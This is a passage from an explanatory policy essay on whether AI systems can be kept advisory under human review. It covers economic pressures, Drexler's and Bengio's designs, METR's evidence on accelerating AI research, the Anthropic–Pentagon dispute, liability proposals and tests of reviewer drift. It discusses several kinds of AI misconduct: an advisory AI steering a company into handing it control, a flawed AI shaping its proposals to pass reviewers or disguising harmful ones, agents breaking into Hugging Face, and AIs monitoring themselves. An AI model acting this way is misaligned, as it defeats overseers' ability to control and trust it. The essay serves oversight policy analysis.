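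But if each error costs $500, the agent loses $1,500 a day and the adviser still earns $100. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are "considerably worse". The economic argument for agents is therefore weakest when errors are expensive, which is also when the safety case for advisers is strongest, provided that whoever chooses the system also pays for its errors.

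The technical reason is that an AI can learn faster if it chooses what to try next. Suppose it needs to find a material's melting point to within one degree, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it chooses each test temperature based on the last result, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests. It would need about a thousand results if it were given tests at evenly spaced temperatures instead. Gwern cites theoretical work in which the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε falls similarly, from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

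But an AI that chooses its own tests can still need permission to run them. A person could approve all ten melting tests in a few minutes. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that first learned to predict human moves in the board game Go and became superhuman by playing against itself. It played those practice games inside a computer, where a bad move harmed nobody. A developer could likewise let an AI act freely in simulations and confine it to advice afterwards. The technical argument is stronger for skills that an AI can learn only through very many real actions. The argument also worries people who want a tool without goals, because training an AI to succeed at tasks may give it goals.

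### Could a planner recommend its own release?

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that an advisory AI might recommend letting it act on its own. Suppose a company asks a planning AI how to double sales with its existing resources. One of those resources is the AI, which may be better at running a sales campaign than anyone on the staff. The best plan may then be to put the AI in charge. The plan could do this implicitly, by requiring the company to consult the AI at every step and follow its advice.

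One commenter objected that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that the tool could do so and the plan it suggested could still be one that turns it into an agent. He conceded that he had only a toy example and that the real question was how far it applied to actual systems.

The historical cases give little support to Armstrong's mechanism so far. Google's software does recommend that advertisers let it choose their bids, but Google designed it to do that. In the other industries, managers wanted the savings without any software recommending the change. The cases fit much better with the process described by another commenter, who asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more like an agent "because each little bit seems like a good idea at the time".

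### Rival developers and rival states

Competition would put a developer at a disadvantage if it were the only one to keep people in charge. Jaan Tallinn argued in 2011 that rival groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for humans. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, described the same pressure in an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin. He said the leading companies focus so much on staying competitive that they make small changes to existing methods and neglect alternatives. He compared the situation of companies and countries to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts rationally by cutting corners and all end up worse off.

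Unlike ordinary businesses, governments may fear that a rival with faster AI could dominate them, which gives them another motive to move quickly. They can also make binding rules for every developer in their territory, but a government that expects its rival to remove human approval has less reason to require it at home.

Customer demand also pushes AI systems toward autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that labs are deliberately making AI more agent-like because users want it and investors are excited about it.

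### Three ways to do without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an early nanotechnology researcher, instead predicted that advanced AI would consist of many services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Some services would develop others, so AI research could be automated without a single general agent that pursues long-term goals. Gwern, who disagrees, summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

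Drexler's services need not be advisory. A service might repair a company's database without asking for approval, as long as the job has a clear end. His proposal limits what each system is for, so it would avoid some of the dangers of a general agent even if people stopped approving individual actions. A critic could answer that customers will still pay somebody to connect the services, and that the connecting program may then behave like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

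*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that changes how the AI itself works. This "Scientist AI" has two parts. One develops theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system is not trained to achieve anything in the world. It could help scientists, contribute to research on safer AI, or act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm.

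Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published a mathematical safety case in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the training method teaches the AI to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true", and never rewards it for what happens after it answers. An AI that gained nothing from persuading people would have no reason to learn how. LawZero argues that serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which the training would penalise as inaccuracy. The proof depends on assumptions that LawZero still wants to test, and does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that use the predictor.

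Bengio partly answers Armstrong in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, arguing that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. A predictor without goals should not hide a plan's dangers to gain power. But if a company asks which plan would sell the most shoes, an honest predictor may still answer that the best plan is to let an AI run the campaign, and the company then has to decide whether to follow good advice.

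Bengio's recent work also shows how easily a predictor can become an agent. He told Wiblin that a program could use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates. Tallinn expected people to use a "master" program like this to turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent. Bengio wants to build such an agent himself, with similar mathematical guarantees, partly because "what the world is demanding and building are these agents".

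An AI without goals can also take part in automated execution. If Bengio's Scientist AI serves as a guardrail, blocking some of an agent's actions and letting the rest proceed, no person decides each case. The advisory restriction and the Scientist AI are therefore separate safeguards, and a developer could use either without the other. The Scientist AI might matter more once people had stopped reviewing.

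Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangers from advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he relies more on rules than on design. He argues that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system, and he recommends building powerful tools that lack at least one of these. For example, a highly capable system could be limited to chip design, or it could be a general research assistant that depends on people to act.

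Aguirre agrees with Gwern that competition favours autonomous systems, and wants governments to prevent them for that reason. Gwern's economic argument is a problem for Drexler, whose forecast depends on customers preferring narrow systems. It is less of a problem for Bengio, who hopes that his design will be as capable as current ones. But LawZero had raised only about $35 million by April 2026, and training a competitive model from scratch would cost billions.

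### What have the AI agents of 2026 settled?

As of 2026, companies widely sell AI agents, and users of coding agents often let them run without approving each command. This shows that people are tempted to turn a tool into an agent, which Karnofsky doubted, at least when the benefits are immediate and the expected harm is small. The spread of agents is also evidence against any forecast that developers would keep to question-answering systems because those were good enough.

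No law confined these systems to advice, so what happened to them doesn't show what would happen under such a rule. It also doesn't settle the dispute between Gwern and Drexler. A coding agent that repairs a checkout page and stops looks much like one of Drexler's services, but the same model can write essays and plan holidays, which is the generality Drexler thought unnecessary. The technical argument remains open too. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text, without acting, but developers now also train them extensively by rewarding success at tasks.

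### How well do the historical cases transfer?

Six features help explain what happened to human review in the earlier cases, and they vary considerably across the likely uses of transformative AI. The table applies them to AI research inside a laboratory, the defence of computer networks, and strategic advice to a government. The entries are judgements about typical conditions, not measurements.

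| Feature | AI research | Cyber defence | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rate | Thousands a day | Thousands a day | A few a week |
| Deadline | None, but waiting slows progress | Seconds or minutes during an attack | Usually days, sometimes minutes |
| Review cost against possible loss | High for routine tests, tiny for a dangerous one | High for one computer, low for a whole network | Tiny |
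| Competitors | A few laboratories | Attackers, more than rival firms | A few states |
| Who bears errors | The laboratory for wasted work, everyone for a dangerous model | Mostly the organisation and its customers | The public and other countries |
| Visibility of a breach | Low outside the company | Low, unless outsiders inspect the records | High if software acts, low if leaders approve everything |
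| Likely outcome | People review selected cases | Software takes reversible actions | A person decides, but may depend heavily on the AI |

Cyber defence most resembles fraud screening. Suppose malicious software infects one computer and the number of infected computers doubles every five minutes. If an analyst takes half an hour to approve a response, 64 computers will be infected by then. Software could disconnect the first one within seconds, and if the alarm was false, an employee would lose an hour's work. A rule requiring approval before disconnecting a computer would probably not last, and it would be hard to defend on safety grounds.

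Shutting down a hospital's entire network is riskier than isolating a laptop, because a mistake could delay treatment for hundreds of patients. Such decisions should also be rare enough for someone on call to make them. Attacking the suspected intruder's computers would need even more caution, because the defender may have identified the wrong country and could not undo the attack. A workable restriction in cyber defence would therefore depend on the action, allowing software to isolate a laptop but not to retaliate.

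Strategic advice to a government looks more like nuclear launch. A cabinet that considers three major proposals a week can spend days on each, and no plausible saving in officials' wages would justify leaving the decision to the AI. The formal rule that the AI only advises could therefore last for decades. But as with nuclear launch, the people deciding may have no independent way to judge the advice. Ministers could stop questioning the AI's recommendations and hardly anyone could tell, because no formal rule would be broken as visibly as if software signed a treaty.

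### Twenty thousand experiments a day

AI research is the most important of these uses, because a laboratory could use its best model to build a more capable one. Suppose a laboratory's AI proposes 2,000 experiments a day and a researcher needs ten minutes to check each. Checking them all would take about 333 hours of work a day, so the laboratory would need about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. At 20,000 proposals a day, it would need about 417.

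Finding 417 reviewers who understand frontier research would be harder than paying them, especially since the laboratory would have to take them away from other work. If a reviewer costs $960 a day and checks 48 proposals, each check costs $20. If the average experiment uses $500 of computing, review adds 4 percent to the bill at either volume.

The delay depends mostly on when the reviewers are available. If each one-hour experiment depends on the last, a laboratory without review completes 24 a day. Ten-minute checks around the clock reduce that to about 20, but if reviewers work only an eight-hour day, the laboratory can start only seven. It could avoid most of this loss by spreading the same 42 reviewers over three shifts, so when a manager blames human review for the delay, the cause may be how the reviewers are scheduled.

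Boredom is harder to solve. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who checks 48 proposals each working day will see a dangerous one about once every eight years. The professional testers who worked with Claude Code missed most dangerous commands within a single session. Reviewers in the laboratory would have more expertise and more at stake, but they would have much longer to get used to approving everything.

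The laboratory would probably adopt exception review, in which people see only the riskiest proposals. If those were 5 percent of 20,000, 21 reviewers would be enough. They might examine experiments that change a new model's training goals or give an agent access to security systems, and leave routine tests to software. This could be safer than having 417 tired people review everything, but it depends on how the 5 percent are chosen, and another AI would probably choose them. Wiblin predicted that companies would automate AI research and justify it by saying that the AI had monitored itself and flagged nothing. Bengio called using an untrusted AI to design its successors the most "crazy, dangerous bet" now under way.

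### Is AI research already outrunning its reviewers?

The best outside evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

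The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the conclusion, although METR was free to publish its overall judgement.

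A doubling of progress may imply a much larger increase in the work that needs checking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough calculation. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She estimates that better algorithms must be arriving two to three times as fast, because growth in computing supplies the rest of the progress and has not accelerated to match. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

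rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

If computing stays the same, labour has to grow with the square of the desired speedup, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the requirement to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. She reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold, a figure she stresses is very uncertain. A commenter discussing a post by Thomas Kwa points out that the gain could be smaller. If half of the work is not coding and cannot be accelerated, faster coding can at most double the output.

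With ten times as much labour, the illustrative laboratory would need 417 reviewers instead of 42 only if it also ran ten times as many experiments. Computing power limits how many it can run, so researchers might instead use the extra labour to design better experiments. The number of proposals to review would then grow more slowly, but each might take longer than ten minutes to understand.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which suggests that human review is not yet slowing Anthropic much. Reviewers may be keeping up, AI may be doing the checking, or people may be approving more with less scrutiny. METR measured only the pace of progress, so we cannot tell which from its findings. The last two are realistic, because people at the software company that He and colleagues studied reviewed a smaller share of code changes as AI increased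 the volume.

Even experts with unusual access can disagree about whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, while Cotra judged from METR's report that it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a quiet change in who approves experiments than a doubling in the pace of research.

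### When the customer rejects the limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a recent test of whether a developer can keep a restriction that a powerful customer dislikes. The company's terms barred using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The first ban resembles an advisory restriction, because it keeps software from killing people on its own. The second also covers surveillance in which a person approves every step.

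According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar terms, and the company refused. In March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

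The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier able to change how Claude behaved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's built-in limits had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. That is a real concern for an army during an operation. But any developer that can enforce a restriction on its AI has some power to change how it behaves, so the argument would apply to many other safeguards.

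On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment. In August, a California court had set aside a separate designation made under a narrower law.

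On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

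Anthropic kept its restriction and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so pressure does not always make a developer give in. But the Pentagon can buy from a company with looser terms, and if it does, the restriction will have little effect on how the military uses AI. The options exchanges gave up their keystroke rules because they wanted customers who traded by computer. Anthropic's customer was a government, which could punish the company as well as buy elsewhere. The Pentagon demanded only lawful uses, so a law against autonomous weapons would exclude them from that demand.

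### Where the comparison with earlier systems fails

The systems in the historical cases were narrow. Knight Capital's router lost $460 million, but it could not understand the firm's procedures or argue convincingly for staying switched on. A transformative AI might be able to do both. If its goals were flawed, it could learn which proposals reviewers approve and present its plans accordingly, so its approval record would look best when review was failing. A well-aligned system might improve review by finding errors that humans miss and explaining them clearly. The stock trading and fraud screening cases offer little guidance on which outcome is more likely.

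Past organisations could also learn from their mistakes. Exchanges cancelled trades, YouTube restored videos, and Michigan and Australia eventually returned money. These failures gave managers or courts a reason to restore review or add limits. A laboratory that released a dangerous AI it could no longer control might not get the chance to learn from its mistake.

The prospect of an irreversible loss should make people more willing to spend time and money on review, as it has with nuclear weapons. But a nuclear launch is one recognisable decision, whereas an AI laboratory might reach a catastrophe through thousands of experiments that each looked too minor for even a ten-minute review. The laboratory would also replace its AI every few months, so years of good advice from earlier models would be weak evidence that the latest one could safely act alone.

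## What could make an advisory restriction hold?

An advisory restriction has the best chance of lasting if companies lose little by obeying it and gain little by only pretending to obey it. In the historical cases, companies usually gave up human review because waiting cost money, checks cost more than they saved, or rivals had already dropped it. Regulators and exchanges have tried to relieve each of these pressures, but their aim was seldom to keep people in charge of decisions, so much of the evidence is indirect.

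### Make speed worth less

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a market maker is offering a share at $40.00 when news makes it worth $40.05. The market maker's computer sends a message to withdraw the offer while nine rivals' computers send orders to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally fast, each is equally likely to be first, so the market maker loses nine times in ten. But a firm that is one microsecond (a millionth of a second) faster than the rest wins every time, so each firm has a reason to keep buying faster equipment.

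*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then execute them together at a single price. The market maker could withdraw the offer at any time before the auction. Being a microsecond faster would help a rival only if the news broke in the last moments of the interval, which would happen about once in 100,000 times. Even then, the nine rivals would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards $40.05.

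*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) estimates that ending races among high-frequency traders would reduce the cost of immediate trades by 17 percent. It puts the total at stake in these races at about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

The US exchange IEX adopted a simpler remedy, delaying incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This gives IEX time to update its view of the market before a fast trader can exploit an outdated price. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and BATS opposed the plan (Fortune, 2016), but the SEC approved it in June 2016 after receiving 474 comments. Federal rules protected only quotes that were "immediately" accessible, so the SEC had to decide that a very small delay still counted as immediate. SEC staff accepted delays of up to a millisecond, according to Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities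 Exchange*.

The best evidence on batch auctions comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange held one every five seconds until 23 March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 of the exchange's largest stocks with similar stocks in South Korea. After the switch, losses to better-informed or faster traders rose 36.4 percent. Effective spreads rose 5.1 percent, or about $1.14 for somebody who buys and later sells $10,000 of shares. The switch did not raise trading costs for less actively traded stocks, and its effect on the accuracy of prices was mixed.

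Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) used Hong Kong for comparison and reached the opposite conclusion, that continuous trading had narrowed spreads. The firm is a leading high-speed trader, so it has a stake in the answer. The pandemic complicates both comparisons, although Indriawan and colleagues left February, March and April out of their main analysis and got similar results when they included those months.

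Taiwan's exchange had a good reason to switch even if investors' costs rose. It reported that the value and number of shares traded both grew by more than 80 percent (*Taiwan capital market has made great progress in 2020*, The Taiwan Monthly, 2021). Some of that growth came from a booming market, but Indriawan and colleagues found that volume also rose relative to Korea. Exchanges earn more when people trade more, which is the main weakness of batch auctions as a voluntary reform. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges have not adopted them.

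Neither remedy gives people time to review an order. A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a light, nearly 600 times as long as IEX's delay. The interval would have to be longer than a review takes, as it is for the auctions that open and close the trading day in New York. If AI laboratories could start large training runs only on the first of each month, a laboratory could spend three days reviewing its plans without falling behind a rival that skipped the review.

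### Give people time to check

Britain has changed the law to give bank staff more time. A bank used to have to carry out a valid payment order even if it had warned the customer about a likely scam, as Evans and Patel explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024). The money had to arrive by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government makes regulations to give banks power to delay and investigate* (2024).

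The rule targets scams in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. A phone call can reveal the trick, and the customer has time to reconsider. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) sets out the limits on delaying a payment. The bank must have reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the first business day after the order. It may wait only as long as it needs to decide whether to make the payment, and it must tell the customer about the delay.

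This is a better model for advisory AI than delaying everything, because most payments still go through at once. But at a large bank, software usually has to flag a payment as suspicious first, and if it misses a scam, nobody uses the extra time. The rule also allows banks to investigate but doesn't require them to, so a bank that wants to save on staff can refuse the payment or let it through.

### Make the company pay for its errors

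Britain also gave banks a financial reason to use the extra time to phone the customer, by making them reimburse victims of these scams. Parliament had told the payments regulator to impose this requirement, as Regulation Tomorrow's *HM Treasury publishes draft SI* (2024) explains, and the requirement took effect in the same month as the power to delay.

Several American proposals would apply the same principle to AI. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress published as a discussion draft in late 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a recent incident of roughly this kind, in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Lori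 Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

A law meant to protect human decisions would reward companies for approving everything unread if it imposed liability only for actions that nobody had approved. Suppose one action in 100 does $10,000 of damage. A careful check costs $15 and catches 60 percent of the harmful actions, while approving an action unread costs 10 cents and catches none. The table shows the company's average cost per action.

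| What the company does | Liable only for unapproved actions | Liable for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | $100 | $100 |
| Somebody clicks without reading | $0.10 | $100.10 |
| Somebody checks carefully | $15 | $55 |

Checking carefully is a company's cheapest option only if approving an action does not remove the company's liability for it. The SAFE draft's liability for "unintended" actions could keep companies liable after approval, but courts might have to decide whether a company intended an action that its employee approved without reading.

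A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. They could not argue in their defense that the AI had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The institute's separate product liability bill would have courts consider a model's human control mechanisms when deciding whether the model was defective. Courts would need to check whether those mechanisms worked, because a mechanism could be a button that people press without reading.

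Liability is weakest against the largest harms. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so if it caused a trillion-dollar disaster, it would bear at most a twentieth of the damage. Ramakrishnan writes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society relies heavily on them to find. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' work before anything goes wrong.

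### Approve the plan instead of each action

An organisation can also keep review manageable by asking people to make fewer decisions. If an agent needs 500 actions to finish a job and each takes 30 seconds to check, reviewing them all takes more than four hours. Reading the agent's plan instead might take ten minutes. People may also pay more attention to plans, since users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands.

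Whether the agent is still advisory depends on how much the plan leaves open. Consider two instructions that an investor might approve:

- Sell 5,000 shares of one named company before noon, for at least $40 each.
- Manage the portfolio, and lose no more than $50,000 this month.

When an investor gives software an order to sell, the investor has made the important decision and the software chooses only the timing. If the investor instead tells the software to manage the portfolio within a limit on losses, it might buy shares in a tobacco company that the investor would have refused, without breaking any limit. The second arrangement is automated execution, although the limit on losses makes it safer.

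A reasonable test of a plan is whether the software would have to stop and ask before doing anything important that the approver might have refused. If so, a person still makes the important decisions, even though nobody approves the individual steps.

Brokers, advertisers and fund managers have relied on budgets and limits for years, but these work only for the quantities they cover. Before the flash crash of 2010, people had approved the sale of 75,000 contracts and the pace of selling but had set no minimum price. Limits also have to apply to the total, because an agent with a limit of $1,000 per purchase can spend $1 million in a thousand purchases.

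Perhaps the greatest weakness of limits is that they are easy to raise, so they can drift upward. A manager who raises a daily limit of $10,000 by 20 percent every quarter will have raised it to about $89,000 after three years, without making a change that looked large. If limits expired unless somebody renewed them, the manager would at least have to reconsider the total.

### Bind every competitor

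A law that applies to every developer prevents them from competing by dropping human review. The SEC's market access rule prevented similar competition over automatic trading limits, since no US broker could lawfully attract customers by letting their orders skip the checks. An investigator can test compliance with such a rule by sending an order over the limit and seeing whether the software blocks it, but it is much harder to test whether a person has thought about an order.

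Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE draft goes further, because many of the riskiest uses of AI may happen inside the laboratory before release. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI, a government body that evaluates AI, order developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would, in effect, let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Companies would face civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

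None of these bills is law. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and a laboratory may replace its best model several times in that period.

American law would also leave foreign competitors free to drop review. The Institute for Law & AI proposes a deal with China that would use "trade throttling" to pace AI development, but any such deal needs a way to detect cheating. Governments could perhaps monitor computing hardware, much as arms-control inspectors count missiles. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* says that a model law published by the Center for AI Policy in 2024 included such monitoring. Limits on computing are easier to verify than a promise to keep AI advisory, because hardware monitoring might reveal that a laboratory was running 20,000 experiments a day but not whether a person had chosen any of them.

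### What could an inspector measure?

An inspector with access to a company can easily test whether its software needs human approval to act by asking all the reviewers to stop work for an hour, without warning the engineers. If the software keeps taking new actions, either it acts unless somebody objects, or people have given it standing permission. This test would catch a change from requiring approval to only allowing a veto, but not a reviewer who approves everything unread.

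To detect that, the inspector can compare reviewers' refusals with the system's errors. Let r be the share of recommendations that reviewers refuse, p the share that are wrong, and d the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch. Since reviewers may also refuse some good recommendations, r is at least p·d, so

d ≤ r/p

If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time and reviewers refuse only 1 percent of its recommendations, they are catching at most a fifth of its errors. The inspector can estimate the error rate by giving experts plenty of time to examine a random sample of recommendations. A falling refusal rate is a sign of drift only if the error rate has not fallen as fast.

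Time per review is another useful measure. A company could inflate it by leaving each recommendation on the screen longer, so the inspector should compare the recorded time with the hours on the payroll. Five reviewers working eight hours have 144,000 seconds between them. If they approved 20,000 recommendations that day, they spent an average of at most 7.2 seconds on each.

Planted errors give the most direct evidence of whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose a regulator requires reviewers to catch 80 percent of planted errors. An inspector plants 50, and the reviewers catch 30, or 60 percent. Allowing for chance, their true catch rate is probably between 46 and 72 percent, so they have failed. The inspector should plant some errors late in a shift, because the people who tested Claude Code became less careful as requests accumulated.

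| Measure | Sign of drift | How a company might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when reviewers stop | Actions continue | Pausing the software during inspections |
| Refusals compared with errors | Refusals fall faster than errors | Refusing harmless recommendations at random |
| Seconds per review | Less time than careful reading takes | Leaving recommendations open on the screen |
| Catch rate for planted errors | The rate falls from one test to the next | Warning reviewers about the test |
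| Actions under standing permissions | Their share of all actions grows | Counting many actions as one |

A regulator could use these figures to define "meaningful human oversight". A company whose reviewers missed too many planted errors might have to run fewer experiments until the reviewers caught more, which would give it a reason to take review seriously. The company would also need to publish the results or give them to the regulator, because managers under pressure to increase output can easily ignore a bad figure that only they have seen.

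The planted-error test may be least reliable for the most capable systems. People can plant only the kinds of mistakes they already know about, but a transformative AI might make subtler ones or deliberately disguise a harmful proposal. Inspectors could ask another AI to write convincing bad proposals, but these might be easier to detect than real ones. A good score would therefore be only weak evidence that review was working, even though a poor score would prove that it was failing.

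### Would the restriction cost too much?

Critics object that restrictions on AI sacrifice its benefits. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two Senate bills, including one that would let consumers sue over harmful AI products, would set back American AI and the economy. The harm can also be more than financial. If an AI system could find treatments that save 1,000 lives a month, a rule that delayed its work by three months would result in 3,000 preventable deaths.

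Gabriel Weil, a law professor, answers the objection to strict liability in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. He argues that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so it should not stop them from building systems that do more good than harm. But developers receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a system would bring society $10 million in benefits and do $3 million of harm, and its developer would earn $2 million. The system is worth running, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would cancel it to avoid losing $1 million.

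The reply is more convincing for a narrow restriction, because requiring approval only for the riskiest laboratory experiments would preserve most of the benefits. The 3,000 lives in the example still count against the rule if it delays that work. People would have to weigh them against the chance that review prevents a larger loss, and no one has a reliable estimate of that chance.

Restrictions can also protect established companies. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 40 percent at one that earns $50 million. The options exchanges' keystroke rules protected their own market makers from faster customers. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting systems that pose little danger. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill, for example, excludes models built for a single, well-defined task in a constrained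 setting.

But established companies do not always favour strict rules. IEX was the newcomer when it proposed its delay, and the large exchanges opposed the delay. In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI law that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might have prevented stronger regulation later. A leading developer can therefore benefit from a weak restriction as well as a strict one, particularly if the law lets it decide what counts as human oversight.
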